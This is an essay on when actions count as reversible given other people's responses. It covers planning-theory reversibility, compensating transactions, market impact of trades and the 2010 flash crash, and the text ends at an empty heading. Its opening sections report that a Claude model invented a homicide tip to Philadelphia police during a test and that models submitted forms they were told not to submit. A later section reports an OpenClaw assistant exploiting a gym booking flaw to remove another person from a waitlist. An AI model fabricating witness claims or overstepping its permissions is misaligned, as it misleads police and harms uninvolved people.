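# Actions whose permanence depends on how other people respond

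## What undoing an action requires of other people

In the everyday sense, an action is reversible if whoever took it can put things back. Sometimes they can do this alone, as when a person moves a file into the wrong folder and then moves it out again. For many actions, it also depends on other people. A sender can delete a message after its readers have acted on it, and a trader can sell back shares after the purchase has moved the price, but the effect on the readers or the price remains. The practical question for a person, a firm or a computer program is whether they can tell beforehand which actions will have effects that remain after a reversal.

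At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes at length from Anthropic's report of 9 October, the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page gave no description. The model asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty.

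Very little came of the tip. A filter marked it as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the police unit that would have vetted it and passed it on, The Indian Express reported, citing the department's statement. Officers learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's tip records, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

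### Had the filter let the tip through

In a variant of this case, the model submits the same words at the same minute, but the filter lets them pass and somebody at the Real-Time Crime Center reads them.

That person probably discards the tip, which is anonymous and contains little detail, and loses a few minutes of work. But the case file might describe a suspect, even though the public page didn't, and a detective who had read that description could mistake the empty phrase "matching the description" for a sighting. The detective might then go back to the street, question residents about a particular man, or tell the victim's family that something new has come in. None of this happened, and nobody has claimed that it nearly did, but nothing the model did ruled it out.

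Because the contact fields were empty, a detective could not have called the sender to check the story, and the sender would never have heard that anyone was taking it seriously. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. Anyone who believed the tip in July would have had 81 days to act on it before learning that a machine had invented it.

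Whether the false tip remained a stray database record or led to a wasted investigation depended on filtering software that neither the model nor Anthropic controlled. Officials did not explain why the filter caught the tip, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Anthropic wrote that the incidents in its report "had minimal real-world impact". That is a fair account of what followed from the tip, mostly because of the filter. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information as if it came from a witness. Pennsylvania's law on false reports makes a similar distinction. As The Indian Express described it, a person commits a misdemeanour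 by giving the police information about an offence while knowing that they have none. On that description, the offence depends on what the informant knew when making the report, whatever the police later do with it. Since the law specifies "a person", its bearing on a language model is doubtful.

Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this interpretation. The model's intent bears on how much to worry about the model, but it would have made no difference to a detective, who would have had only the words on the form.

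What other people did after the model sent the submission would therefore determine whether it was permanent, but not whether it was wrong.

### What counts as putting things back

The *agent* is whoever takes the action, here Claude Haiku 4.5. The *principal* is the person or body for whom the agent acts, here Anthropic. A *third party* is anyone else, here the police, the victim's family, and the people who live on the street the tip named. Third parties often respond through machines they have set up, so a police department's spam filter counts as part of its response, just as a detective's decision would.

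*Restoration* means returning everything that matters to its state before the action. *Compensation* is a later action that makes up for an effect without removing it. If a shop charges a customer's card twice but cancels the second charge before any money moves, it has restored the earlier state. If it refunds the money a week later, after the customer has missed a rent payment and paid a late fee, the refund only partly compensates the customer. Adding a voucher worth more than the fee might leave the customer better off than before, but the landlord would still have a record of the missed payment.

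The same distinction between restoration and compensation applies in Philadelphia. Deleting an unread tip from a spam folder comes very close to restoration. Telling a detective that a week's work rested on an invented tip is a correction, which is a form of compensation. It prevents further wasted work but doesn't recover any of the week already lost.

Undoing an action never returns the world exactly to its earlier state, since at least a server log will remain. That is why the phrase is "everything that matters". The *residue* of an action is what still differs from the earlier state after the agent has done all it can to undo it. An undo is good enough if the residue is acceptable, which can depend on whose losses count. A detective's lost week, for example, does Anthropic no harm. Third parties' losses have to count as well as the agent's and the principal's. Otherwise, almost any action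 with a delete button would pass as reversible, however much damage it did to outsiders.

Although the tip turned out to be mostly harmless, it still affected other people. Police staff had to trace the record and find out what had happened to it. The department did not say which homicide the tip concerned, so any family with a case on the site may have wondered whether it was theirs. These effects came more from the disclosure than from the tip, but without the tip there would have been nothing to disclose. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, judged that the submission did not seem to have diverted police resources, which is about right for July but slightly understates the effect on police in October.

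The *undo window* is the time during which undoing an action still leaves an acceptable residue. It differs from a deadline built into a product, which sets how long the reversal command works, such as the few seconds a mail program holds a message before sending it or the thirty days in which a shop takes back a coat. The undo window can close much sooner, because it closes when somebody does something that the command cannot reverse. The window was still open after 81 days for the tip in the spam folder, but it might have closed by lunch for a tip that a detective read over breakfast on 19 July. The agent would have had no sign of which case it was in.

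A window for undoing an action is also useless to people who don't know there is anything to undo, and for 72 days nobody at Anthropic knew. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and the complaint is reasonable even though the delay turned out to do little harm. If the same message had been sorted less fortunately, the delay would have used up whatever time there was to put things right.

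Whether an agent can issue a reverse command is a separate question from whether doing so will restore things to how they were. The agent can answer the first by checking the system in front of it, for example whether there is a delete button or whether the market is open for a sale. The second is about the state of the world afterwards, including the knowledge and money of people the agent has never met.

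Whether an action has been withdrawn and whether it still affects other people are separate questions, and the answers can differ in either direction. Suppose the tip site had offered a button for withdrawing a submission, and the model had pressed it an hour after a detective read the tip. The record would have vanished, but the detective would have gone on believing the tip. In the actual case, nobody withdrew anything for more than eleven weeks, yet the homicide investigation was no different from what it would have been without the tip. People tend to confuse the two questions because the answers coincide in private work, where undoing an edit to a document that nobody else has opened restores the document.

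### Two ways in which other people matter

Other people's responses can defeat an undo. An agent may successfully reverse its own step after someone else has already acted on it, but the reversal doesn't undo what that person did. For example, a detective may already have knocked on a door, or a reader may have cancelled a trip because of a message the sender later deleted.

Alternatively, undoing an action can consist of someone else's response. A person who sends money to the wrong account may have no way to reverse the transfer themselves. They or their bank can ask for it back, but in the simple case the money returns only if the recipient agrees to return it.

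The difference matters most when the third party does nothing. A false tip that everyone ignores has almost no lasting effect, but a mistaken payment is lost if the recipient ignores every letter asking for it back. To judge whether it can undo a message, an agent has to predict whether anyone will act on it before the retraction arrives. For a payment, it has to predict whether the recipient will respond and will still have the money when asked to return it. Evidence that people respond slowly should therefore make the agent more confident that it can undo a message and less confident that it can recover a payment.

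Many actions involve both. If a detective had passed the Philadelphia tip on to colleagues, Anthropic could have sent a correction later, but it would have come too late for the interviews already done. To undo the rest, the colleagues themselves would have had to read the correction, believe it and drop the suspicion they had formed.

A trade changes the price at which others buy and sell, so a trader who reverses it faces a market that has already reacted. Deleting a message does not undo what people have already done because of it. An offer can become a binding contract once the other side accepts it. A mistaken payment comes back only if the recipient returns it or someone with power over the recipient intervenes. An accusation or a blunder changes what people think of someone, and a retraction has to change their minds again.

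### Labelling an action before taking it

Developers sort the actions of AI agents into classes such as "reversible" and "irreversible", so that an agent can take reversible actions on its own but must stop and ask before irreversible ones. A *label* is the class given to an action before anyone takes it. Anthropic did something similar in plain words when it told the model in the July test never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

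Most items on that list are actions an agent can recognise from the page in front of it, such as logging in. "Destructive" is different because it describes an effect. A few sentences typed into a tip form may do real damage if a detective believes them, but do none if a filter discards them.

A flat ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from searching a library catalogue, which generally means submitting a form. The tip is too easy an example in one respect, because inventing a witness for the police is a bad idea whether or not a spam filter catches the tip, and there was no benefit to set against the risk. The label matters more for actions that are worth taking only if they can be undone, which include much ordinary trading, writing and bargaining.

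Anthropic's report also describes simpler failures, in which models made mistakes about the system. In a separate evaluation, Search Engine Journal recounts, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it mistook the button for a step before a confirmation page. In another case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A clearer page, or a model that read the page better, would have avoided these mistakes.

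Even if the model had known every line of the form's code, it would not have known how the filter would sort the tip or what a detective would make of it. The action had to be labelled before 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, but the label's accuracy depended on what strangers would do afterwards. It is unclear how well any agent could have predicted that.

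## When permanence depends on the response

A diner who cancels a restaurant booking can usually get the table back by booking again a minute later. After an hour, another party may have it, although the diner does the same thing in both cases.

A workable definition is based on the best undo available to the agent and the responses third parties might plausibly make. An action is *reversible* if the residue, meaning whatever the undo leaves unrepaired, is acceptable under every plausible response, *irreversible* if it is acceptable under none, and *response-dependent* if it is acceptable under some but not others. The best undo may include different steps for different responses, such as booking again online and phoning the restaurant if the table has gone.

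No single work gives the definition in this form. It combines ideas from automated planning, which distinguishes a guaranteed way to undo an action from a possible one, with ideas from database research on how to withdraw a result that others have already used. "Response" here includes what people do without knowing about the original action. The people who take the diner's table have never heard of the diner, but their choice still prevents the diner from getting it back.

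### One action, several labels

On a wet Tuesday in February, an agent might leave "somebody else takes the table" out of the set of plausible responses and count the cancellation as reversible, but it could not do so on Valentine's Day. Somebody has to decide how unlikely a response must be before it is excluded. The set can't include every conceivable response, because almost any action that touches outsiders would then be response-dependent. It also can't include only the most likely response. A reader would probably have thrown away the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so sending it would then count as reversible. The cut-off presumably has to depend on the stakes. A diner can ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a table, but nobody should ignore the same chance of sending detectives after an innocent man.

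Planning researchers face a similar choice when they define reversibility. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible relative to a chosen set of starting states. The set may contain every state the model can describe, or only the states the agent can reach from where it begins. An action can be reversible across the smaller set but not the larger one. A starting state could include whether anyone else is looking for a table that evening, so the cancellation might be reversible across quiet evenings but not across all evenings.

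How soon someone tries to undo an action also matters. Suppose someone cancels a reservation for the last table, and other requests for it arrive at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that the table is still free after *t* hours is e^(−t/2), which is about 99% after one minute, 61% after an hour and 14% after four hours. Any label for how reversible the cancellation is must therefore specify the delay.

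Whether an action is called permanent also depends on whose losses are considered, as an incident at an Australian gym shows. According to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), a man named Andrew was fourth on a waiting list for a class and asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to find him a better slot. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the top of the list. Andrew moved up to third. When he asked the assistant to undo the change, it replied that it could not restore the person, who would have to rejoin at the back. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the public on cyber security, likewise said the agent "was unable to reverse" the removal (ASD, 2026). Both accounts are based on an ABC News report, which relied on what Andrew told it.

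If only Andrew's losses count, there was nothing to undo, since he had gained a place. For the person removed, the assistant's reply doesn't establish that the removal was permanent. The assistant had no command for putting someone back at the top of the list, but the gym's staff may well have been able to edit it, and asking them was part of the best available way to undo the removal. Whether the removal was permanent therefore depended on the gym's response.

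### A possible way back and a guaranteed one

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, a 2024 conference paper by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, studies how to undo actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In their setting, the agent knows every outcome an action might have but sees which one occurred only after acting. A plan for undoing an action is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives the next step for each state the agent may reach.

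An action has a *weak reversal* if, after each of its possible outcomes, some run of events under the policy leads back to the original state, though other runs may not. It has a *strong reversal* if the policy can end only in the original state and never enters a state from which the original can't be reached. A strong reversal works whichever of the modelled outcomes occur, provided an assumption about repeated attempts holds. That assumption matters a good deal when people are involved.

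Their example is airing a room, which opens both the door and the window. Trying to close the door may fail and leave it open. Trying to close the window may break it, and no action in the model repairs a broken window. Airing the room therefore has only a weak reversal, meaning that with luck everything ends up closed and intact. Med and colleagues then change the model so that closing the window is safe when there is no draught. If the door was closed to begin with, the agent can now push it until it shuts and then close the window. Taking the steps in this order guarantees the result, which makes it a strong reversal.

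If the uncertain outcomes are other people's responses, an action with a strong reversal is roughly a reversible action, and one with only a weak reversal is response-dependent. The correspondence does not hold for irreversible actions. Med and colleagues informally describe irreversibility as having no way to undo any of an action's effects, but their formal definition counts an action as irreversible if even one of its possible outcomes has no way back. So they classify closing the window in a draught as irreversible, although an agent that closes it without breaking it can reopen it by airing the room again.

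The Philadelphia tip would be irreversible by the same rule, because one possible outcome was a detective wasting a week on it. The three-way definition puts both cases in the middle class. The difference may not matter much when an agent is deciding whether to ask permission, since it has reason to ask either way, but it does affect what the agent can do about the problem. A response-dependent action sometimes becomes reversible if the agent acts sooner or if fewer people see the result. Neither change helps if the action is irreversible under every response.

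Reversing an action also requires knowing what the situation was before. Med and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that an agent can toss as often as it likes. If the coin originally showed heads, the agent tosses until heads comes up again, and likewise for tails. No single policy works for both cases, because the agent has to remember which side was up. An agent can copy a file before overwriting it, but it cannot copy what a detective believed about a case before reading a tip, and the detective may not remember precisely.

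### What the way back costs

Even when an action is guaranteed to be reversible, reversing it may cost too much. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assigned a cost to each step and calculated the cost of a reversal in the best and worst cases. In their example of a program that shops for someone, returning a shipped item costs 10 units and every other step costs 1.

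The program searches for a suitable item, adds it to the cart and places the order. When the program tries to add the item, either the item goes into the cart and the program can remove it, or the item becomes unavailable first and the program has to search again for a suitable item. Removing and searching each take one step, so the program can always undo the addition in one step.

Undoing the order means getting back to where the program stood just before it, with a suitable item in the cart:

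| Situation | Steps back | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Cost after *n* failed attempts to add the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item added to cart | remove it | 1 | does not apply |
| Order placed, not yet shipped | cancel, search, add | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 2*n* |
| Order placed and shipped | return, search, add | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | 12 + 2*n* |

The last column follows from the chance that adding fails. Each failure adds one unit to the program's total for the attempt and another for a new search, and the model doesn't limit how often this can happen. After shipping, the total is 12 in the best case but has no upper limit in the worst case. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish this kind of reversal, which is certain to succeed eventually but may take any number of units, from one with a finite worst case. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before any action that lacks an acceptable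 worst-case bound. Developers of agent software have begun to approach this idea with reversibility scores.

The cost is unlimited only because the program requires a suitable item to be in the cart again. A customer who only wants to get rid of the order can stop after cancelling or returning it, at a cost of 1 or 10. Whether the worst-case cost is finite therefore depends on what has to be restored, which is a judgement about what matters to the customer.

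The example involves other people, but the model represents them only as outcomes and prices. The shop decides how soon to ship, and an item may become unavailable because of other shoppers. Returns always succeed in the model, although a real seller can dispute the condition of the goods or go out of business. The prices cover only the program's own steps, so the total leaves out what the seller spends on inspecting and repacking a returned item.

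Canonaco and colleagues also tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and could certify at least a weak reversal for 900 of them. For 383 of those, they found a reversal with a finite worst case. For another 506, the guaranteed reversal they found had an unlimited worst case, but 504 of these actions came from a single problem set, so the result may not apply to guarantees in general. The 506 may also have reversals with a finite worst case that the search missed, because it looked at only part of each problem.

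The tests could not classify 813 actions, more than four in ten, which is a better reason for caution. This happened even though the worlds were small and artificial, the model included every possible outcome, and no calculation ran out of time. Larger worlds would also make the calculations harder. Med (2025) showed that deciding whether a weak reversal exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For strong reversals the problem is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent working among people would have to solve this problem without a complete list of outcomes.

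### Asking again

The guarantee in a strong reversal depends on what planners call the *fairness assumption*, which is that if an agent repeats an action forever, each of its possible outcomes occurs again and again. An agent that keeps pushing a sticking door will therefore eventually shut it. The same is true of loading a parcel onto a lorry, another example from Med and colleagues, in which a failed attempt leaves the parcel where it was.

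This assumption often doesn't hold for people. Someone who has decided to keep a mistaken payment will probably give the same answer to the tenth letter asking for it back as to the first. Unlike a door, a person can also change between attempts, by getting annoyed, blocking the sender, or holding out for a better offer.

A refusal can be permanent even when each new request has some chance of success. Suppose the recipient has a 50% chance of agreeing to the first request, and each refusal halves the chance for the next one, to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. The chance that they never agree is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%, however many requests the sender makes. If the chance stayed at 50%, the recipient would be certain to agree eventually. In planning models, this certainty comes from treating each attempt as starting from the same state. The state could include the recipient's growing irritation,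 but then some states would be impossible to reverse.

Even when the assumption holds and the planner's guarantee that the money will eventually come back is correct, it may come back too late. If the sender needs the money for rent within five weeks and each weekly request has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of getting it back in time is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

People are not always less dependable than mechanisms such as doors. A shop that must accept returns by law, and has a counter for them, may be a more reliable way to undo an action than most machinery. Fairness, the assumption that every possible outcome occurs sooner or later, also applies to harmful outcomes. Under it, an agent that submits invented tips often enough will eventually reach a reader who believes one. A developer responsible for thousands of such actions has to expect some unlikely responses.

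### Withdrawing something others have used

Database engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database treats as one unit, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If a transaction fails halfway, the system uses its log to restore the old values. This is enough if no other transaction has read the new values. If another transaction has read them and used them in a calculation, the system has to cancel that one too, and then any transaction that used its results. Engineers call this chain *cascading aborts*.

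Most systems prevent the chain by hiding unfinished changes. Other transactions wait until the first one *commits*, or becomes final, and after that the system offers no way to undo it. Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz argued in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) that this is too restrictive for long pieces of work. Designers who share a plan for weeks cannot wait for each other to finish before looking at it. People also sometimes learn that a transaction should never have happened only after it has become final.

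The paper proposed a *compensating transaction*, which removes the effects of the original transaction but leaves intact the later transactions that depended on it. Its example is a customer returning goods to a shop. The sale may have triggered an order to the supplier for more stock and put the customer on a mailing list. Somebody has to decide whether the customer gets cash or store credit, whether the supplier's order stands, and whether the customer stays on the list. The result has to be consistent, but it need not match the state the database would have reached without the sale.

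Korth and his co-authors judge a compensation by comparing what happened with a hypothetical history in which the dependent transactions ran and the mistaken one did not. If an account holds $100, the bank credits $50 by mistake and the customer then deposits $30, subtracting $50 leaves $130, as if the mistake had never occurred. If a program instead adds a 10% bonus after the mistaken credit, the balance rises to $165. Subtracting $50 then leaves $115, but without the mistake the customer would have had $110. The bank can take back another $5 if it knows about the bonus. But if the program had instead approved a loan because the balance reached $150, and the customer had spent the loan on a car, no adjustment to the account would produce the history without the mistake.

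People who rely on a message resemble dependent transactions, but they differ in important ways. A database can roll back a program that has read a wrong value, because the log holds the earlier data and the program will run again with the right value as if nothing had happened. A detective who has read a false tip can't be reset this way. The system can also trace which transactions read the value, whereas the sender of an anonymous tip has no list of the people who saw or heard about it. Finally, Korth and his co-authors require that a compensation, once begun, run to completion, but nothing guarantees that a correction sent to people will do so.

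Hiding the change until it is final works better for people, as long as they can wait. A mail program does this when it holds a message for a few seconds before sending it, because a recipient who has not seen the message cannot depend on it. The drawback, which also troubled the database researchers, is that people who need the information have to do without it in the meantime.

Nine years before Korth, Gray (1981) compared transactions to contracts, using a wedding as his example. He wrote that the law annuls a contract only if it was illegal in the first place, and that the parties deal with a bad one by "further compensating transactions (including legal redress)". On this view, people could always respond to a final transaction with another one, but it was uncertain how much of the damage the second would repair.

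### Buyers who are in trouble at the same time

The definition needs refining when the same event makes someone want to undo an action and also affects how other people respond. Suppose a company buys a steel mill and plans to sell it if the business goes badly. Only other steel companies have much use for the mill, and anyone else would pay for little more than the land and the scrap. If the company fails because it was badly managed, healthy rivals may pay close to full price. If it fails because demand for steel collapses, its rivals are short of money too, and the sale recovers only a fraction of the purchase price.

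Suppose rivals can pay a good price for the mill in nine years out of ten. If the company would want to sell in every bad year but in only one of the nine good years, half of its attempts to sell would fall in bad years. Its chance of recovering the price when it wants to sell is then 50%, not the 90% it might have expected, even though its assumptions about the mill and the market were correct.

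The set of plausible responses should therefore contain those that are plausible when the agent wants to undo the action, which may be very different from those on an average day. The same can happen with the restaurant booking. A diner who cancels an outdoor table because of forecast rain will want it back when the forecast improves, which is when other people will also want to eat outside.

### A final transfer that others reversed

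Other people's responses can also undo an action that is permanent under the rules of its system. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The attacker moved a large part of the fund's money into an offshoot that the attacker controlled. Ethereum had no command for reversing a transfer, which its supporters regarded as one of its main attractions. But the fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

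In July most of the people running the network switched to new software that moved the money to where the investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept using the old version of the ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's transfer still stands.

The attacker did not want to undo anything, so the case fits the definition only if we consider the best way the investors could undo the attack. The investors had no technical means of their own and had to persuade many strangers to change the rules. The strangers agreed partly because the sum was large and many of them had invested in the fund. Someone who mistyped an address that week and sent their savings to the wrong account would have depended on the same strangers, who would have had far less reason to help.

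## Trades that move the market

If a trader buys shares by mistake while the market is open, somebody else will usually buy them within seconds. Selling the shares restores the trader's *position*, meaning the shares they hold, but the mistaken purchase also changes their cash, the price at which everyone else trades, and what other traders do before the sale.

When a trader's purchase pushes up a share price, selling the same number of shares always restores the trader's original shareholding. It recovers the cash only if the sale brings in as much as the purchase cost. The sale may not bring the price back down, and it does nothing for anyone who paid the higher price in between.

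### Why an order moves the price

Dealers who quote prices have to allow for customers who know more than they do. Albert Kyle modelled this in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In the simplest version, one trader knows what a share will be worth, and many others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The dealer sees only the sum of their orders. A large net purchase makes it more likely that the informed trader is buying, so the dealer raises the price.

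The price rises by an amount λ for each share in the net order. Kyle showed that λ = s/(2u), where s is the standard deviation of the share's value, given what the dealer knows, and u is the standard deviation of the crowd's net order. If s is $2 and u is 10,000 shares, λ is a hundredth of a cent, so a net order to buy 5,000 shares raises a $50 price to $50.50. With a bigger crowd, the same order would move the price less because it would be weaker evidence that someone knows more than the dealer.

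The dealer can't tell a mistaken order from an informed one of the same size, so both move the price equally far.

In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (2001), Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss divided *market impact*, the change in price that a trade causes, into two parts. *Temporary impact* is the extra amount a buyer pays to find enough sellers quickly, and it affects only that trade. *Permanent impact* shifts the price for every later trade as well.

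### Selling the shares back

Suppose permanent impact is linear, as in Kyle's model, so that each share bought raises the price by a hundredth of a cent and each share sold lowers it by the same amount. An agent mistakenly buys 5,000 shares in one order, which raises the price from $50.00 to $50.50, and it pays $50.50 per share. It then sells them in one order, which lowers the price back to $50.00, and it receives $50.00 per share. The agent's position and the price are back where they started, but the agent has lost $2,500.

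Most of that loss comes from placing each trade as a single order. If the agent split each trade into 50 orders of 100 shares, it would buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, at nearly the same prices. It would then lose only $50, not counting the temporary impact of all 100 orders.

If permanent impact were not proportional to order size, traders could profit from their own effect on the price. Suppose permanent impact grew with the square root of order size, so that one share moved the price by 1 cent and a block of 100 shares moved it by 10 cents. A trader could buy 100 shares one at a time, pushing the price up by $1, and then sell them as a block, pushing it down by only 10 cents. The trader would have paid about 50 cents above the starting price on average and received 90 cents above it, and could then repeat the trade. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*,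 proved that when permanent impact does not vary over time, only a linear form rules out such schemes, though temporary impact can take other forms.

If they are right, buying shares and selling them back does not permanently change the price by itself. Any lasting change must come from what other people did while the price was away from its starting point. Someone may have bought at $50.40 and kept the shares, or someone else may have taken the rise as a sign of good news and told clients about it.

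### How large the effect is on average

Large investors normally split an order into many small ones, and researchers call the whole series a *metaorder*. Its average impact follows a simple formula known as the square-root law:

impact ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, σ is the share's volatility (roughly, how far its price typically moves in a day), and Y is a constant close to 1. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, an order for 10% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. An order a tenth as large still moves it by 0.2%.

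Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated an unbroken run of purchases or sales by one trader in one stock as a metaorder, and estimated the power of Q that best fitted the impact in each of 2,299 sets of stock data. The average was 0.489, very close to the square root's 0.5. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks, but estimates from simulated data that obeyed the law exactly varied almost as much, at 0.062, so most of the differences between stocks were probably sampling error. The constant Y averaged 0.84, which would lower the 0.63% in the example to 0.53%.

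That is unusually strong evidence for a law about human behaviour, though it comes from one exchange and only heavily traded stocks. An agent that knows a stock's volume and volatility can estimate fairly well, before trading, how much its trade will move the price on average.

Trading slowly may not help much. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another analysis of Tokyo data, states that the average impact does not depend on how long the metaorder takes. This seems to conflict with Almgren and Chriss's model, in which trading faster costs more. The conflict with Huberman and Stanzl is smaller than it first appears, because they require only the permanent part of the impact to be linear, so the square-root part can exist as long as it fades.

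### How much of it fades

In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2019), Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues tracked prices after about 8 million institutional metaorders in US shares between January 2007 and June 2010. On average, about two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the close of the same day. About a third remained after roughly 50 days, once the researchers had adjusted for investors who kept trading in the same direction on later days. In the worked example, the price would be 0.63% higher when the order ended, 0.42% higher at the close, and 0.21% higher ten weeks later.

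The last figure is uncertain, because when Bucci and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve to the same data, the impact eventually fell to zero, with a margin of error of 19% of its level at the end of the first day. An earlier study by Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues (2014), also called *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, used one investment firm's trades and removed the price changes that the firm had predicted when it decided to trade. According to Bucci and colleagues, about 15% of the initial impact remained after 15 days.

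Removing the predictions matters because an investor who correctly predicts a rise will buy before it happens, and the price will then stay up whether or not the purchase contributed. Bucci and colleagues' average combines truly informed orders, whose impact they argue should not fade, with uninformed orders, whose impact they argue should fade to nothing if markets are efficient.

A mistaken order contains no information, so its effect on the price should mostly disappear without anyone selling anything. Suppose the agent in the example notices its mistake after ten weeks, when the price is only 0.21% above where it would have been. Selling the shares then pushes the price down by 0.63%, to 0.42% below that level, until the impact of the sale fades too. If the agent cared only about the price, it would do better to keep the shares. The sale also reduces what other people selling that day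 get for their shares.

### One order among many

These figures are averages over thousands or millions of orders. If a share's price moves by 2% on a typical day, it can easily fall after a purchase that raised it by 0.42%. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with no trend, the chance that the price closes below its level before the order is about 42%, compared with 50% without the order.

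The comparison gets harder with time because the impact shrinks while other price movements accumulate. The standard deviation of those movements grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 14% after 50 days, when the remaining impact is 0.21%. A researcher would need about 18,000 independent orders to distinguish an average impact of that size from zero. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) gives this growing noise as the main reason the fading of impact is hard to study. Its artificial metaorders, built from public trading records, showed a decay pattern very close to the one Bucci and colleagues measured, but the paper also left the long-run level open.

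An agent can therefore know the average effect of orders like its own fairly well but can't see what its own order did, because it never observes what the price would have been without that order. This also makes it hard to check, after undoing a particular trade, whether the remaining effect is acceptable.

The noise affects the agent's cash more immediately. An agent that holds a mistaken $1 million position overnight will typically gain or lose about $20,000 from price movements unrelated to its order. That can easily exceed the cost of moving the market, so the agent has a reason to sell quickly even though a quick sale costs more in temporary price impact.

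### When exchanges cancel trades

A trader who buys shares by mistake can sell them back, but that is a second trade and does not undo the first. An exchange can instead cancel the first trade, which returns the shares to the seller and the cash to the buyer. Exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at prices so far from normal that they count as "clearly erroneous", but the person who made the mistake cannot invoke those rules alone.

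On 6 May 2010, an already bad day for US shares, one institution used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*. Buyers were already scarce, and the fall in prices spread from futures to shares. Five days later, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, told Congress that the Dow Jones index of large companies had lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m. and regained 543 of them in about a minute and a half (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*).

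Some individual shares fell much further. One opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40. Schapiro thought that stop-loss orders may have contributed. A stop-loss order becomes an order to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a price the investor has chosen. Investors had placed these orders days or months earlier, and their brokers' computers carried them out. Where ordinary buyers had withdrawn, the best remaining bid could be a *stub quote*, a placeholder of a penny that a dealer never expected anyone to accept.

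After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Schapiro's early count was 286 securities. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the regulators' final report in September counted more than 20,000 canceled trades in over 300 securities, and many more trades at badly depressed prices were left to stand.

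Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it at $15 got the share back, because that price was 62.5% below $40. An investor who sold at $17, 57.5% below, did not get it back and was about $23 a share worse off once the price recovered. Neither could have known the threshold at 2:45, because it had not yet been set. Slides from the SEC (2010) give a preliminary count of 1,682 trades at losses between 50% and 60%. If the SEC measured those losses from about the same starting prices as the exchanges did, all of these trades fell short of the threshold.

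Cancelling trades also turned some traders' profits into losses. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $38 a few minutes later expected to make $23. When the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the resale stand, the trader owed a share they no longer had, and replacing it at $40 meant a loss of $2. FOW reports that some firms considered the possibility of cancelled trades when deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon. That possibility gave buyers a reason to stay out of the market when sellers needed them.

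In September 2010 the SEC approved a trial of new rules for cancelling trades. The Federal Register (2012), where the US government publishes such rules, describes their purpose as setting clearer standards and reducing the exchanges' discretion.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

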